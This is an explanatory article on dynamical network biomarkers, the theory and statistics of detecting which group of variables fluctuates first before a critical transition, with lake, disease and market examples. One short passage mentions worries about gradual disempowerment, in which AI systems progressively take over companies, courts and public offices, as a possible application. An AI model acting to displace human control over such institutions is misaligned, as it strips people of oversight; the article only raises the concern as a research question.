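# Dynamical network biomarkers and finding which part of a system moves first before a critical transition

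## What are a critical transition and a dynamical network biomarker?

A critical transition is a system's abrupt change from one stable state to another when slowly changing conditions pass a threshold. Researchers have applied the idea to asthma attacks, market crashes and sudden shifts in ocean currents. A dynamical network biomarker (DNB) is a group of measured quantities that, shortly before such a change, fluctuate more, correlate more strongly with each other, and correlate less with everything outside the group. Luonan Chen, Rui Liu, Zhi-Ping Liu, Meiyi Li and Kazuyuki Aihara proposed DNBs in 2012 to detect a disease just before it sets in, a problem from systems biology, which studies living things as networks of interacting parts.

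### A lake that turns murky

A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Some systems have two stable states under the same outside conditions. Shallow lakes are perhaps the best-documented example (Dakos, 2011, *Expecting the Unexpected*). In one state, the water is clear and plants grow on the bottom. The plants hold the mud in place and take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, which keeps the water clear enough for the plants to get the light they need. In the other state, the water is murky and there are no plants. Waves stir up the bare mud, algae bloom, and seedlings cannot establish themselves in the dark water. Each state maintains itself through positive feedback, a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause.

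Suppose a little more fertilizer washes into the lake from the surrounding farms each year. The nutrient level is the control parameter, the slowly changing condition that moves the system toward or away from the threshold. For a long time the lake looks much the same. Eventually there are so many nutrients that the plants can no longer keep the water clear enough for their own growth, and the lake turns murky. Cutting nutrients back to just below that point does not restore the lake, because feedbacks now keep the water murky. The nutrient level has to fall much further, to a second threshold, before the water clears.

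Dakos pictures the lake as a ball in a landscape of valleys, where each valley is a stable state. Rising nutrients make the ball's valley smaller and shallower. Near the threshold, a slight push is enough to send the ball over the hill into the next valley, and at the threshold the first valley disappears.

Ecologists disagree about how many real lakes fit this picture. Measurements from a single year scatter widely. When researchers average several years of data from hundreds of lakes, the relationship between nutrients and algae looks smooth and shows no sign of two separate states. So the lake illustrates the theory well but is weaker evidence for it than textbooks used to suggest.

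Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, distinguish three reasons a system can jump. A slow change in a parameter can remove the old stable state, random disturbances can throw a system out of a state that is still stable, or a parameter can change so fast that the system fails to keep up. Their example of the slow kind is a colony of budding yeast that experimenters diluted more and more heavily. Cell density changed only slightly as the dilution factor rose, until the whole colony collapsed at a factor of about 1,600. The warning signs below apply to this slow kind of change, and not to sudden disturbances such as a hurricane flattening a healthy forest.

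### Why recovery slows down

Suppose a storm stirs up the mud in a clear lake. Far from the threshold, the water might settle in a few days. Close to it, the same storm might leave the water cloudy for weeks, because the processes that restore clear water are now barely stronger than those that work against them. This slowing recovery from small disturbances is called critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009), a review that did much to spread the idea, notes that it can be proved mathematically for any continuous model in which a stable state disappears the way the clear lake does.

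The direct way to test for slow recovery is to push the system slightly and time its return. Nobody can do that to the climate, and few doctors would do it to a patient. But small disturbances affect almost every real system all the time, so slow recovery also shows up in the system's ordinary fluctuations, which researchers can measure.

A single variable is enough to see how. Take the murkiness of the lake, measured once a day, and let y be its distance from the usual value. Each day the lake keeps a fraction λ of yesterday's deviation and receives a fresh random disturbance ε:

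y(tomorrow) = λ · y(today) + ε

If λ is 0.5, half of any disturbance remains after a day. As the lake approaches the threshold, λ rises toward 1, and when it reaches 1, disturbances stop fading. In a system with many variables, the equivalent of λ is the dominant eigenvalue, which measures how much of the slowest-fading disturbance remains after each time step.

The variance of y is the average of its squared distance from the mean, so it measures how widely the variable swings. Call it V, and call the variance of the daily disturbances σ². Multiplying a quantity by λ multiplies its variance by λ², and the new disturbance has nothing to do with the old deviation, so the two variances simply add: V = λ²V + σ². Solving for V gives

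V = σ² / (1 − λ²)

The formula gives these values when σ² = 1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the variable.

| Fraction kept, λ | Variance | Standard deviation | Days until half of a disturbance is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2.29 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.09 | 69 |

The weather over the lake is the same in all three rows, so slower recovery alone raises the variance almost fortyfold. The variance also rises as recovery slows in continuous time, where a recovery rate replaces λ. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives this variance as σ² divided by twice the recovery rate, so halving the rate doubles the variance.

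The table also helps explain an apparent disagreement about how early the warning comes. Scheffer and colleagues report that in models the slowing typically begins far from the threshold. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying early-warning signals of critical transitions with strong noise*, hold that signals based on this slowing appear only when the system is sufficiently near the threshold. Both can be right, because recovery can weaken for a long time before the fluctuations grow noticeably. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 the variance grows by a third, which would be hard to detect in a modest data set, while between 0.9 and 0.99 it grows nearly tenfold.

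A rise in variance alone is ambiguous, because stormier weather would also raise it without changing λ. Autocorrelation helps to separate the two cases. It measures how closely a variable's value resembles its value one step earlier, where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means a perfect match. For the simple lake model it equals λ, whatever the size of the disturbances. Scheffer and colleagues describe its rise as a growing "memory" in the system, meaning only that the effects of old disturbances last longer. In their simulation of a harvested population, raising the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6 brought the population close to collapse. The correlation between successive values rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091.

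Slowing down also occurs before thresholds where the change is steep but reversible, with no second stable state. Rising variance and autocorrelation therefore suggest that some threshold is near, but they do not show whether the system could return after crossing it.

### The stage before disease

Chen and colleagues applied this picture to medicine. In their account, many diseases develop abruptly rather than smoothly. The body stays in a normal state for a long time, passes through a short pre-disease state and then drops into the disease state. The more recent *Detection of critical transition states in complex diseases* keeps this scheme. It describes the normal state as stable and able to absorb disturbances, and the disease state as equally stable, which is why patients seldom recover from it. Between them is what the paper calls the critical state, the limit of the normal state, where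 stability is low but the right treatment may still return the patient to health. The lake goes through the same three stages, with murky water as the disease state.

The 2012 paper tries to solve two difficulties in detecting that a patient is in the pre-disease state. The first is that average levels of gene activity or of proteins in the blood differ little from those of a healthy person, just as the lake stays clear until shortly before it turns. A test that compares averages will therefore mostly miss the pre-disease state.

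The second difficulty is the shortage of samples. A sensor in a lake can record a value every hour for years, which is plenty for estimating variance and autocorrelation. A patient gives a few blood or tissue samples, sometimes only one. With five samples of a normally distributed variable, the estimate of its standard deviation is typically off by about a third, so one variable alone can show little. But laboratories can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each sample at once. Chen argued in a 2016 conference talk, *Detecting early-warning signals of critical transitions for complex systems*, that a large number of measurements per sample can make up for the small number of samples.

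### The three criteria

When a system has many variables, the relations between them are also evidence. Correlation measures how closely two variables move together, from −1, where one always falls as the other rises, through 0, where knowing one doesn't help you guess the other, to 1, where they rise and fall together. Only the strength of the correlation matters for a DNB, so a pair that always moves in opposite directions counts as closely linked.

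When the system nears the transition, at least one group of variables should meet three criteria:

- The standard deviation of each member rises sharply.
- The correlation between members, positive or negative, becomes strong.
- The correlation between members and variables outside the group becomes weak.

The original papers call these variables the dominant group; "leading group" is a plainer name. In the lake, one might expect algae, suspended mud and plant cover to form it. Near the threshold, all three would swing widely, and plant cover would almost always fall when algae increased. The number of ducks, which used to follow plant cover a little, would now seem unrelated to it. This loss of correlation is the least intuitive criterion, but like the others it follows from the mathematics of how disturbances fade in a network. A system with only one variable has no correlations to measure,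 and Liu and colleagues point out that the method then reduces to ordinary critical slowing down.

They add that the criteria can hold even when every variable belongs to the group. The warning is then real but does not identify which part of the system moves first.

An ordinary biomarker, such as blood sugar for diabetes, has an abnormal level because the disease is already present. *Detecting early-warning signals of type 1 diabetes and its leading biomolecular networks*, a 2013 study of diabetic mice, contrasts ordinary biomarkers, which separate the sick from the healthy, with DNBs, which should separate those about to fall ill from the healthy. How well a DNB does this has to be tested on data. Each gene in the group may have an unremarkable level, because a DNB is identified by how much the levels vary and how they vary together.

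The signal is also temporary. Once the system settles into its new state, it is stable again and the group's fluctuations return to normal. A researcher who studies only patients with established disease could therefore miss the leading group, even with excellent data.

The criteria don't refer to genes, and outside biology the same idea is called a dynamical network marker (DNM). Liu and colleagues applied it to a lake and to financial data around the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. Ito, Hasada and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability*, treated 186 participants in the Tokyo Stock Exchange as the interacting variables and looked for those whose trading became more erratic in the days before large price movements.

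Sectors of an economy or branches of a government could in principle take the place of traders. Some researchers worry that people will lose influence step by step as AI systems take over running companies, courts and public offices, which they call gradual disempowerment. If these functions passed to AI systems abruptly, could such a group show which sectors move first?

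## Why would one group of variables stand out before a transition?

Near a threshold, one combination of variables recovers from disturbances much more slowly than any other. The variables in that combination fluctuate widely and together, while the rest of the system behaves much as before. Chen and colleagues derived the three criteria from this in their 2012 paper. The general derivation needs some linear algebra, but a system of two variables shows the main idea.

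### Two variables that feed each other

We can measure the algae and the suspended mud in the lake as deviations from their usual levels. Suppose that each keeps 0.6 of its own deviation from one day to the next and gains 0.3 of the other's, because more of either makes it harder for the plants to keep the water clear.

If a storm raises algae and mud by 1 unit each, both are at 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 the next day. If algae rise by 1 while mud falls by 1, the next day's values are 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and −0.3. The joint deviation therefore keeps 90% of its size each day, while the opposed deviation keeps 30%. These two patterns are the system's modes, combinations of variables that shrink by a fixed fraction at each step while staying in the same proportion to each other. The joint pattern is called the slow mode because it shrinks more slowly.

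Every other disturbance is a mixture of a joint and an opposed deviation. For example, if the algae rise by 2 and the mud doesn't change, that equals a joint deviation of 1 plus an opposed deviation of 1. After five days, 0.59 of the joint part remains and almost none of the opposed part, so algae and mud are both about 0.59 above normal, even though the disturbance hit only the algae.

If the feedback strengthens so that each variable picks up 0.39 of the other's deviation, the joint pattern keeps 99% of its size each day and the opposed pattern keeps 21%. If random disturbances of equal size hit algae and mud independently, the correlation between them rises from 0.65 to 0.96, and each variable's standard deviation nearly triples. At 0.4, the joint pattern stops fading and the lake has reached its threshold.

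### The general derivation

Liu, Aihara and Chen (2013), in *Dynamical network biomarkers for identifying critical transitions and their driving networks*, set out the same argument for any number of variables. Let Z(k) be the list of all measured quantities at time k, for instance the activity of several thousand genes on a given day, and let P be the control parameter. The system follows some rule

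Z(k+1) = f(Z(k); P)

The argument requires only that the system has a resting state Z̄, which f leaves unchanged, and that the system stays close to it, so f itself can be unknown.

Close to the resting state, any smooth rule is nearly a straight-line rule. Write x for the deviation Z − Z̄. Then

x(k+1) = J · x(k) + noise

where J, the Jacobian matrix, is a table of influences. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount that a small deviation in variable j today adds to variable i tomorrow. For algae and mud, the table has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.3 elsewhere.

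The next step replaces the measured variables with modes y1, y2 and so on, chosen so that none of them influences the others:

y_i(k+1) = λ_i · y_i(k) + ζ_i(k)

Each λ_i is an eigenvalue of J, and ζ_i is the random disturbance that reaches mode i. The number of modes equals the number of variables. Each one behaves like the single murkiness variable of the previous section, so the same algebra gives its variance, and a nearly identical calculation gives the covariance of two modes (the average product of their deviations):

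Var(y_i) = κ_ii / (1 − λ_i²)

Cov(y_i, y_j) = κ_ij / (1 − λ_i λ_j)

Here κ_ii is the variance of the noise on mode i, and κ_ij is the covariance of the noise on modes i and j.

As the control parameter nears its threshold, the dominant eigenvalue λ1 approaches 1 while the others do not. The variance of y1 then grows without limit, but the other variances and all the covariances stay bounded. With λ1 = 0.99 and λ2 = 0.5, the variance of y1 is about fifty times its noise variance, whereas the covariance of y1 and y2 is only about twice κ_12, because κ_12 is divided by 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505.

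Finally, the derivation returns to the measured variables. Each one is a weighted sum of modes:

z_i = z̄_i + s_i1·y1 + s_i2·y2 + …

The weight s_i1 is the variable's loading, its share in the slow mode. Collecting the terms that contain Var(y1) gives

Var(z_i) = s_i1² · Var(y1) + terms that stay bounded

Cov(z_i, z_j) = s_i1 · s_j1 · Var(y1) + terms that stay bounded

The criteria follow from these two lines. A variable with a non-zero loading gains variance without limit as λ1 approaches 1, and a variable with zero loading does not. The correlation of two variables is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it depends on both loadings:

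- If both loadings are non-zero, Var(y1) dominates the top and the bottom of the fraction alike and cancels. The correlation approaches 1, or −1 if the loadings have opposite signs.
- If only one is non-zero, the top stays bounded while the standard deviation of the loaded variable keeps growing underneath it. The correlation approaches 0.
- If both are zero, Var(y1) doesn't appear anywhere, and the correlation settles at some ordinary value.

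The middle case explains why correlation with outside variables falls, which is the odd criterion. The loaded variable now swings so widely for other reasons that the movement it shares with the outside variable is a small fraction of its total. The connection between the two has not weakened, since their covariance is about the same as before.

Liu, Aihara and Chen list two more results about the variables outside the group. Their standard deviations do not change drastically, and neither do their correlations with each other. A search for the group doesn't use these results, but they can serve as a check, because a disturbance that hits the whole system would violate them.

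The derivation also works in continuous time, where the dominant eigenvalue approaches 0 from below instead of approaching 1. *Several Indicators of Critical Transitions for Complex Diseases Based on Stochastic Analysis* (Wang, Li and Zou, 2017) derives this case and gets the same division into loaded and unloaded variables.

The approach is appealing partly because the number of variables hardly matters. A cell has thousands of interacting genes, and no one can write down their equations. But close to this kind of threshold, the fast modes have died away by the time anyone takes a measurement. The 2013 review then uses a standard result, the centre manifold theorem, to show that one or two variables are generally enough to describe the remaining motion.

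### One number for three criteria

The composite index combines the criteria:

I = (SD_in × PCC_in) / PCC_out

SD_in is the average standard deviation of the group's members. PCC_in is the average absolute Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) between members, and PCC_out is the same average between members and outside variables. Liu and colleagues (2015) add a small constant to the denominator so that it can never be zero.

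Three variables are enough to see it work. Suppose the system has three independent modes, each with noise of variance 1. The eigenvalues λ2 and λ3 stay at 0.5 while λ1 rises. The measured variables are

z1 = y1 + y2

z2 = y1 + y3

z3 = y2

So z1 and z2 take part in the slow mode and z3 doesn't, although z3 has something in common with z1 through y2.

| λ1 | Standard deviation of z1 (same for z2) | Correlation of z1 and z2 | Average correlation with z3 | Index |
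|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.57 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 7.18 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 87 |

The index rises about 38-fold. The standard deviation and the outside correlation each contribute a factor of 4.4, and the inside correlation contributes a factor of 1.9, since it can't rise above 1. On a logarithmic scale, more than a third of the rise comes from the outside correlation, which is the denominator of the index and is hardest to measure when it is small. With five samples, two unrelated normal variables have an average absolute correlation of 0.42, and with ten samples 0.27. A researcher with five samples per stage could not see the fall from 0.35 to 0.08 in a single pair. Averaging over thousands of outside genes does not help, because the errors don't cancel when the signs are ignored.

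Averaging the standard deviations of algae in milligrams per litre and plant cover in per cent makes no sense, so the variables need a common scale first. Wang and colleagues use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They prove that, like the standard deviation, it grows without limit for loaded variables and stays finite for the others.

The 2012 paper tests the derivation on a simulated network of five genes that regulate one another. As the control parameter approached its threshold, the genes tied to the slow mode fluctuated increasingly and moved together, while their correlations with the remaining genes dropped. This result supports using the linear approximation in a nonlinear model, but it tests only the mathematics, because the simulation's equations have the required kind of threshold built in.

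### A small loading is enough to spoil the pattern

The example above gives z3 a loading of exactly zero. Let it have a slight share in the slow mode instead, one tenth of the share that z1 and z2 have:

z3 = y2 + 0.1·y1

Nothing else changes.

| λ1 | Average outside correlation, zero loading | Average outside correlation, loading 0.1 | Index, zero loading | Index, loading 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
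| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 87 | 12 |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 866 | 25 |

The outside correlation dips slightly and then climbs, so the predicted loss of correlation does not appear close to the threshold, where it should be clearest in theory. The slow mode adds 0.01 × Var(y1) to the variance of z3. This contribution is negligible at first, but it reaches about 0.5 at λ1 = 0.99 and overtakes the 1.33 that z3 gets from y2 near λ1 = 0.996. From then on, z3 effectively belongs to the group. The index still rises, but by a factor of 13 over the whole table instead of 375, and nearly all of that rise comes from the standard deviation.

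A variable's loading is exactly zero if no variable in the slow mode influences it, directly or through intermediaries, though it may influence them. This can happen where influence runs one way, as from rainfall to a lake. In a network where every variable influences every other, directly or indirectly, and all the influences are positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that every loading is non-zero. If the signs are mixed, a zero loading would require the influences to cancel exactly.

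The ducks from the previous section, for example, follow plant cover a little, so their loading is small but not zero. Their correlation with the plants might fall for a while as the lake approaches its threshold, but if the lake came close enough, their numbers would start to fluctuate with everything else.

Liu and colleagues mention in passing in 2015 that the conditions hold even when every variable belongs to the group. In a closely connected system, one should expect this in the limit. The group is distinct from the other variables only during an intermediate period, when the slow mode already dominates some variables but barely affects others. The length of that period depends on how unequal the loadings are.

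Membership is therefore a matter of degree, and it may be better to estimate the loadings than to decide which variables belong to the group. Near the threshold, the loadings can in principle be estimated from the covariance matrix, the table of covariances between all pairs of variables. This matrix comes to consist almost entirely of the products s_i1·s_j1 times Var(y1), so the main direction of variation, which principal component analysis extracts, lines up with the loadings. *On the covariance matrix of the stationary distribution* (Oku and Aihara, 2018) reformulates the theory in these terms and discusses how principal component analysis relates to the Jacobian matrix.

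In the 2012 paper's terms, the loaded variables lead the transition. A variable's loading measures how strongly the slow mode appears in it, but doesn't show whether the variable also causes the change.

### What the derivation takes for granted

Chen and Li (2016), in *The decrease of consistence probability*, list the conditions, each of which can fail. The system has a resting state. At some value of the control parameter, one eigenvalue or a pair of them reaches 1 in absolute value. A system can reach this threshold by changing a single parameter. The threshold is also local, meaning that the loss of stability shows up in the immediate surroundings of the resting state. The noise is small and normally distributed.

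The noise must be small, because the straight-line rule holds only near the resting state and a large disturbance could knock the system into the other valley early. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) defines how small the noise must be for thresholds like the lake's. Let ε be the speed at which conditions change divided by the speed at which the system itself moves. If the noise level is far below the square root of ε, the jump should come close to the calculated threshold. If the noise is larger than that, the jump tends to come before the system gets near the threshold, and the slow mode may never become slow enough to notice.

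The variance formulas also require conditions to change slowly, because they describe a system that has had time to settle into its pattern of fluctuation under fixed conditions. At λ1 = 0.99, a system that starts at rest needs 69 days to reach three quarters of its eventual variance. If the farms around the lake double their fertilizer use within those 69 days, the formula describes a state that the lake never reaches. Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* that the classical reasoning assumes a nearly fixed resting state throughout the period analyzed. They mention methods that loosen this requirement by estimating the influence table around the observed state as conditions change.

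This explanation assumes a single slow mode. If λ2 in the three-variable example had risen to 0.98 by the time λ1 reached 0.99, z3, which has no share in the slowest mode, would have a standard deviation of 5.0 instead of 1.15. Its average correlation with z1 and z2 would be 0.29 instead of 0.08, and the correlation between z1 and z2 would drop from 0.97 to 0.81. There would then be two overlapping groups, and the index would mix them. If a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches 1 in size together, the system tends to oscillate, and two variables that follow the same cycle a quarter-turn apart have a correlation near 0, although both belong to the group. The 2013 review's derivation covers the case in which all eigenvalues are real and different.

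Recent work on single-variable warnings has arrived at much the same list of conditions. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) proves that slowing down will show in a chosen measurement if the slow mode is simple, well separated from the faster ones, excited by the noise and visible in that measurement (meaning it has a non-zero loading), and if the modes are not so nearly parallel that the calculation breaks down. In the theorem, the leading term of the variance is the noise on the slow mode times the square of the measurement's loading, divided by 1 − r², where r is the dominant eigenvalue. The DNB derivation gives the same expression.

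Loadings also matter in climate models. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) examines an energy-balance model, a simple climate model that tracks incoming and outgoing heat, as it approaches a cold state. Deviations fade more slowly along one direction than across it. That direction combines overall cooling with a change in the temperature contrast between low latitudes and the middle and high ones. Measurements of a quantity unrelated to that combination would show little sign of the transition, even when it was close.

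The condition on excitation reveals a weakness in the criteria, which stronger disturbances can satisfy even when the system's stability has not changed. The standard deviations and correlations in the example depend on λ1 only through Var(y1), which is κ_11 / (1 − λ1²). If λ1 stays at 0.5 but the disturbances on y1 have a standard deviation of 6.1 instead of 1, Var(y1) is about 50, as it was for λ1 = 0.99, and the bottom row of the first table is the same, including the index of 87. A series of common shocks, which are outside events that move several variables at once, can therefore produce the complete signature of a DNB.

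As with a single variable, autocorrelation can distinguish a slow mode from one that is only driven by strong noise. For z1, it is 0.98 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. But measuring it requires closely spaced samples, which few patients provide.

### When the noise is strong

Markets, ecosystems and cells are all noisy, so the small-noise condition rules out many of the systems that people most want to monitor. Liu and colleagues tried to remove this condition in 2015. In the valley picture, strong noise shakes the ball out of its valley while the valley still exists. The 2015 paper treats this as a change in a probability distribution. Before the jump, the ball spends nearly all its time in the first valley, and after some point it is more likely to be in the second.

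The method therefore follows summary statistics of the state instead of the state itself. For one variable x, the analyst computes the mean u and variance v over a moving window of, say, ten observations and treats them as two new variables. For n variables there are n means, n variances and n(n − 1)/2 covariances, which makes n(n + 3)/2 new variables. The analyst then looks for a leading group among these and computes the composite index for it.

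The new variables are less noisy than the original, because the average of ten independent values has about a third of the standard deviation of a single value. In the paper's one-variable simulation, the original variable had a standard deviation above 1, and the window statistics had standard deviations below 0.4. The new variables also have their own threshold. If the rule that moves x is curved, the average push on x differs from the push at the average position by roughly half the curvature times the variance. The equation for the mean therefore contains the variance, so stronger noise shifts the point at which the resting state of the pair (u, v) disappears. In the simulation, that point came well before the threshold of the noise-free system, near where the noisy system jumped.

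For linear systems and for normally distributed variables, means and covariances describe the distribution completely, and the translation is exact. Otherwise, the equations for the variance contain higher statistics such as skewness. The method drops these and treats the resulting error as additional small noise.

This was tested on a simulated network of 18 genes with strong noise, which yields 189 new variables. The standard deviations and autocorrelations of individual genes gave no usable warning before the transition. Neither did the largest singular value, which measures the strongest joint fluctuation in the data. But the index for a group of 27 of the new variables rose sharply just before the transition.

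Another analysis used records from Erhai Lake in Yunnan, China, which cover 11 quantities from 1883 to 2009, or 77 after the translation. The index for a group of 21 variables peaked around 2002. The lake's algae changed abruptly between 2001 and 2005, so the peak came during the shift and is weak evidence that the index gives advance warning. Each index value is also calculated from a 59-year window, and a long-term trend within that window can raise variances and correlations by itself.

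The translation needs more data, an acknowledged drawback, because each mean or variance is computed from a window of observations. For most patients, it isn't feasible to collect ten observations for every value of every new variable. The method also assumes that all the data come from before the jump and that the system does not flicker, or briefly visit the other state, as noisy systems often do before they jump.

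The index also cannot predict when a jump will happen if chance decides the timing. Two identical lakes with the same index could turn murky years apart. Liu and colleagues find that stronger noise makes the distribution change earlier, and that a jump becomes more probable as the system approaches the threshold. Under strong noise, a rising index is therefore best read as a sign that a jump is becoming more likely.

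## How is the leading group found in data?

The derivation starts from known loadings, but in a real study the loadings are what the researcher wants to find out. With 1,000 genes there are 2^1000 possible groups, far too many to check one by one. Practical searches therefore discard most of the variables and sort the rest into a manageable number of candidate groups. No standard method exists, as Koizumi, Oku and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying pre-disease signals before metabolic syndrome in mice by dynamical network biomarkers*, point out, but most searches follow roughly the same steps:

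1. Collect samples at several stages, along with samples from healthy controls.
2. Put all variables on a common scale.
3. Keep the variables that fluctuate more than in the controls.
4. Cluster these variables by correlation.
5. Calculate the composite index (fluctuation times inside correlation, divided by outside correlation) for each cluster.
6. Pick the stage and the cluster with the highest index.
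7. Compare the result with what the same data give after resampling or shuffling.

In a simple example, *Detecting early-warning signals of type 1 diabetes and its leading biomolecular networks* used gene activity in the lymph nodes of 35 mice from a strain that develops diabetes spontaneously, measured at six ages between 10 days and 20 weeks. The study applied hierarchical clustering directly after scaling the data. This method starts with every gene as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most strongly correlated clusters. The study stopped merging when the next merge would have produced a cluster with an average correlation below a cut-off.

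To set the cut-off for each age, the study generated 100,000 pairs of random lists, each as long as the number of mice, and took the correlation that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. It then used the index to select the best cluster at each age. The best clusters at 10 days and 8 weeks scored well above those at the other four ages, so the study reported two leading groups, of 95 and 96 genes.

### Where the analyst has to choose

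The way the data are scaled affects which genes look unstable. The diabetes study divided each gene's activity by its activity in a control. Scatter in gene activity tends to be proportional to its level, so on this scale a gene that doubles its activity also roughly doubles its standard deviation, without any loss of stability. Koizumi and colleagues took logarithms, which largely removes this effect. *Using Multi-objective Optimization to Identify Dynamical Network Biomarkers as Early-warning Signals* (Vafaee, 2016) divided by the standard deviation of the controls. With only a few controls, that standard deviation can be too low by chance, which makes the gene look erratic at the disease stage.

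Filters differ even more. Koizumi and colleagues ranked genes by the ratio of their standard deviation in obesity-prone mice to that in control mice and kept the top 10%. Vafaee kept only genes whose average activity had at least doubled or halved, which cut 13,214 genes to 304. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that averages barely change before the transition. A study of lung tumours that change type, *Oxidative stress-triggered Wnt signaling perturbation characterizes the tipping point*, limited its search to 3,092 genes that separate the two tumour types in a different set of patients. This filter also relies on averages, but it avoids using the same data twice.

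Koizumi and colleagues replaced clustering with two more cut-offs. They kept the half of the remaining genes whose correlations with each other had risen most, then removed any gene among the 80% whose correlations with outside genes had risen most. They tried many combinations of the three percentages and kept one that gave a sharp peak in both fluctuation and correlation at a single age. This gave a group of 147 genes at five weeks. They omitted the correlation with outside genes from the final score because it behaves as predicted only if some loadings are exactly zero, and it stayed almost constant for their 147 genes.

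Such choices can change when the warning appears. In 2012, Chen and colleagues analysed data from mice that had inhaled phosgene, a poisonous gas, and placed the pre-disease state 8 hours after exposure. Vafaee searched the same data with an evolutionary algorithm, which starts from 500 random groups of genes and repeatedly recombines the best. The algorithm looked for groups whose index was high at one time and low at the time before. It found a group of 16 genes that placed the pre-disease state at 4 hours. Vafaee interpreted the widespread fluctuation at 8 hours as a sign that the mice were already ill.

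### Many animals instead of one animal over time

The theory describes how one system fluctuates over time. Koizumi and colleagues had to dissect a mouse to measure gene activity in its fat, so each mouse gave one measurement. Like most biological studies, theirs used variation among several animals of the same age in place of variation in one animal over time.

One snapshot of many animals has the same distribution as many snapshots of one animal if all the animals follow the same rules, have the same resting state, are equally far from the threshold and receive independent disturbances. Inbred mice of the same age in identical cages come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but patients with different genes, diets and medical histories do not.

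Lasting differences between individuals mostly hide a warning. In the single-variable model from the first section, the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.26 as λ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, so the standard deviation doubles. If lasting differences between the animals add a variance of 5 at both stages, the total rises from 6.33 to 10.26, and the standard deviation grows by only 27%. Koizumi and colleagues acknowledge that such differences explain part of the variation they measured.

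Differences in timing are worse because they can create a false warning. For example, two unrelated genes might each have a standard deviation of 1 and rise by 3 units when an animal falls ill. If half the animals sampled are already ill, each gene's standard deviation is 1.8 and the correlation between the two is 0.69. If one of them previously had a correlation of 0.4 with a third gene that the illness doesn't affect, that correlation drops to 0.22. The two genes then meet all three criteria although nothing has slowed down. The pattern also disappears once every animal is ill, as the theory predicts for a real leading group.

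A flaw in the samples can have the same effect. Most of the biological functions that stood out among Koizumi and colleagues' 147 genes concern reproduction, such as sperm production. The fat came from around the epididymis, which lies against the testis, and traces of neighbouring tissue in one or two samples would raise the expression of all these genes together without affecting the others. Koizumi and colleagues instead suggest that existing knowledge may be too limited to describe a group found in such a new way.

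Repeated samples from the same individuals would solve much of this, since researchers could subtract each individual's own average and see who had already changed. Blood can be sampled repeatedly, and Koizumi and colleagues planned to adapt the method to it. They also estimated that the mice would recover most slowly from a disturbance at five weeks, but they calculated this from the covariance matrix of the same 147 genes. A mixture of healthy and ill animals would increase those covariances too, so the estimate adds little independent evidence.

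### What chance produces with few samples

With four samples of two unrelated, normally distributed variables, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so 5% of unrelated pairs have a correlation stronger than 0.95 in either direction. 1,000 genes form 499,500 pairs, and if none were related, about 25,000 pairs would still pass a 5% test by chance.

| Samples | Average strength of correlation between unrelated variables | Correlation needed for a 5% test of one pair | Correlation needed for at most a 5% risk of any false pair among 499,500 |
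|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.9999999 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.99998 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

With more samples, a pair can pass the test at a lower correlation, but 25,000 false pairs still pass if the cut-off stays at 5%. More samples help because they allow a stricter cut-off. The diabetes study applied its 5% cut-off to each pair separately, with four to seven mice per age.

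The false pairs also form clusters. With four samples, each of 1,000 unrelated genes has an absolute correlation above 0.95 with about 50 others. Any two of those 50 must have an absolute correlation of at least 0.80 with each other, because both nearly match the same gene. With 20,000 genes, each would have about 1,000 such matches. The second leading group in the diabetes study, with 96 genes, comes from the age with only four mice. Tight correlation inside that group is therefore weak evidence for it, and the case rests on the other two criteria.

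Filtering by fluctuation has a similar problem. Even if no gene's variability changes, a comparison of five diseased and five control animals will find that one gene in ten has a standard deviation at least twice as high in the diseased group. If a researcher keeps only those genes, their average standard deviation will be about 36% higher at the chosen stage than at any other, because the filter selected genes with high values there. A graph of the group over time would then peak at the chosen stage even though nothing had changed. Koizumi and colleagues chose their genes from the five-week data, so their peak at five weeks has to be judged against this baseline.

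Searching for the highest index adds to the bias. If a chance cluster has a 1% probability of exceeding some value, the highest index among 200 independent chance clusters has an 87% probability of exceeding it. Trying several stages and several sets of cut-offs raises this probability further.

### Tests of the winning group

A resampling test can correct for the search only if it repeats the search on each resampled dataset. Vafaee compared the winning groups with random groups of the same size. A group chosen over 100 rounds of searching for a high index will nearly always score higher than random groups, even in pure noise. *Identifying Key Genes as Progression Indicators of Prostate Cancer with Castration Resistance* compared its index with scores from shuffled expression values. If the shuffling treats each gene separately, it also destroys the ordinary correlations between genes found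 in any healthy tissue, so real data will again score higher too easily.

A fairer test would subtract each stage's average, shuffle whole animals between stages, and rerun every step, including the choice of cut-offs. Repeating this a thousand times would show how high the best index gets when the stage labels are random. This accounts for chance and selection, but it would not catch a mixture of healthy and ill animals in one stage, because that is a real difference between stages.

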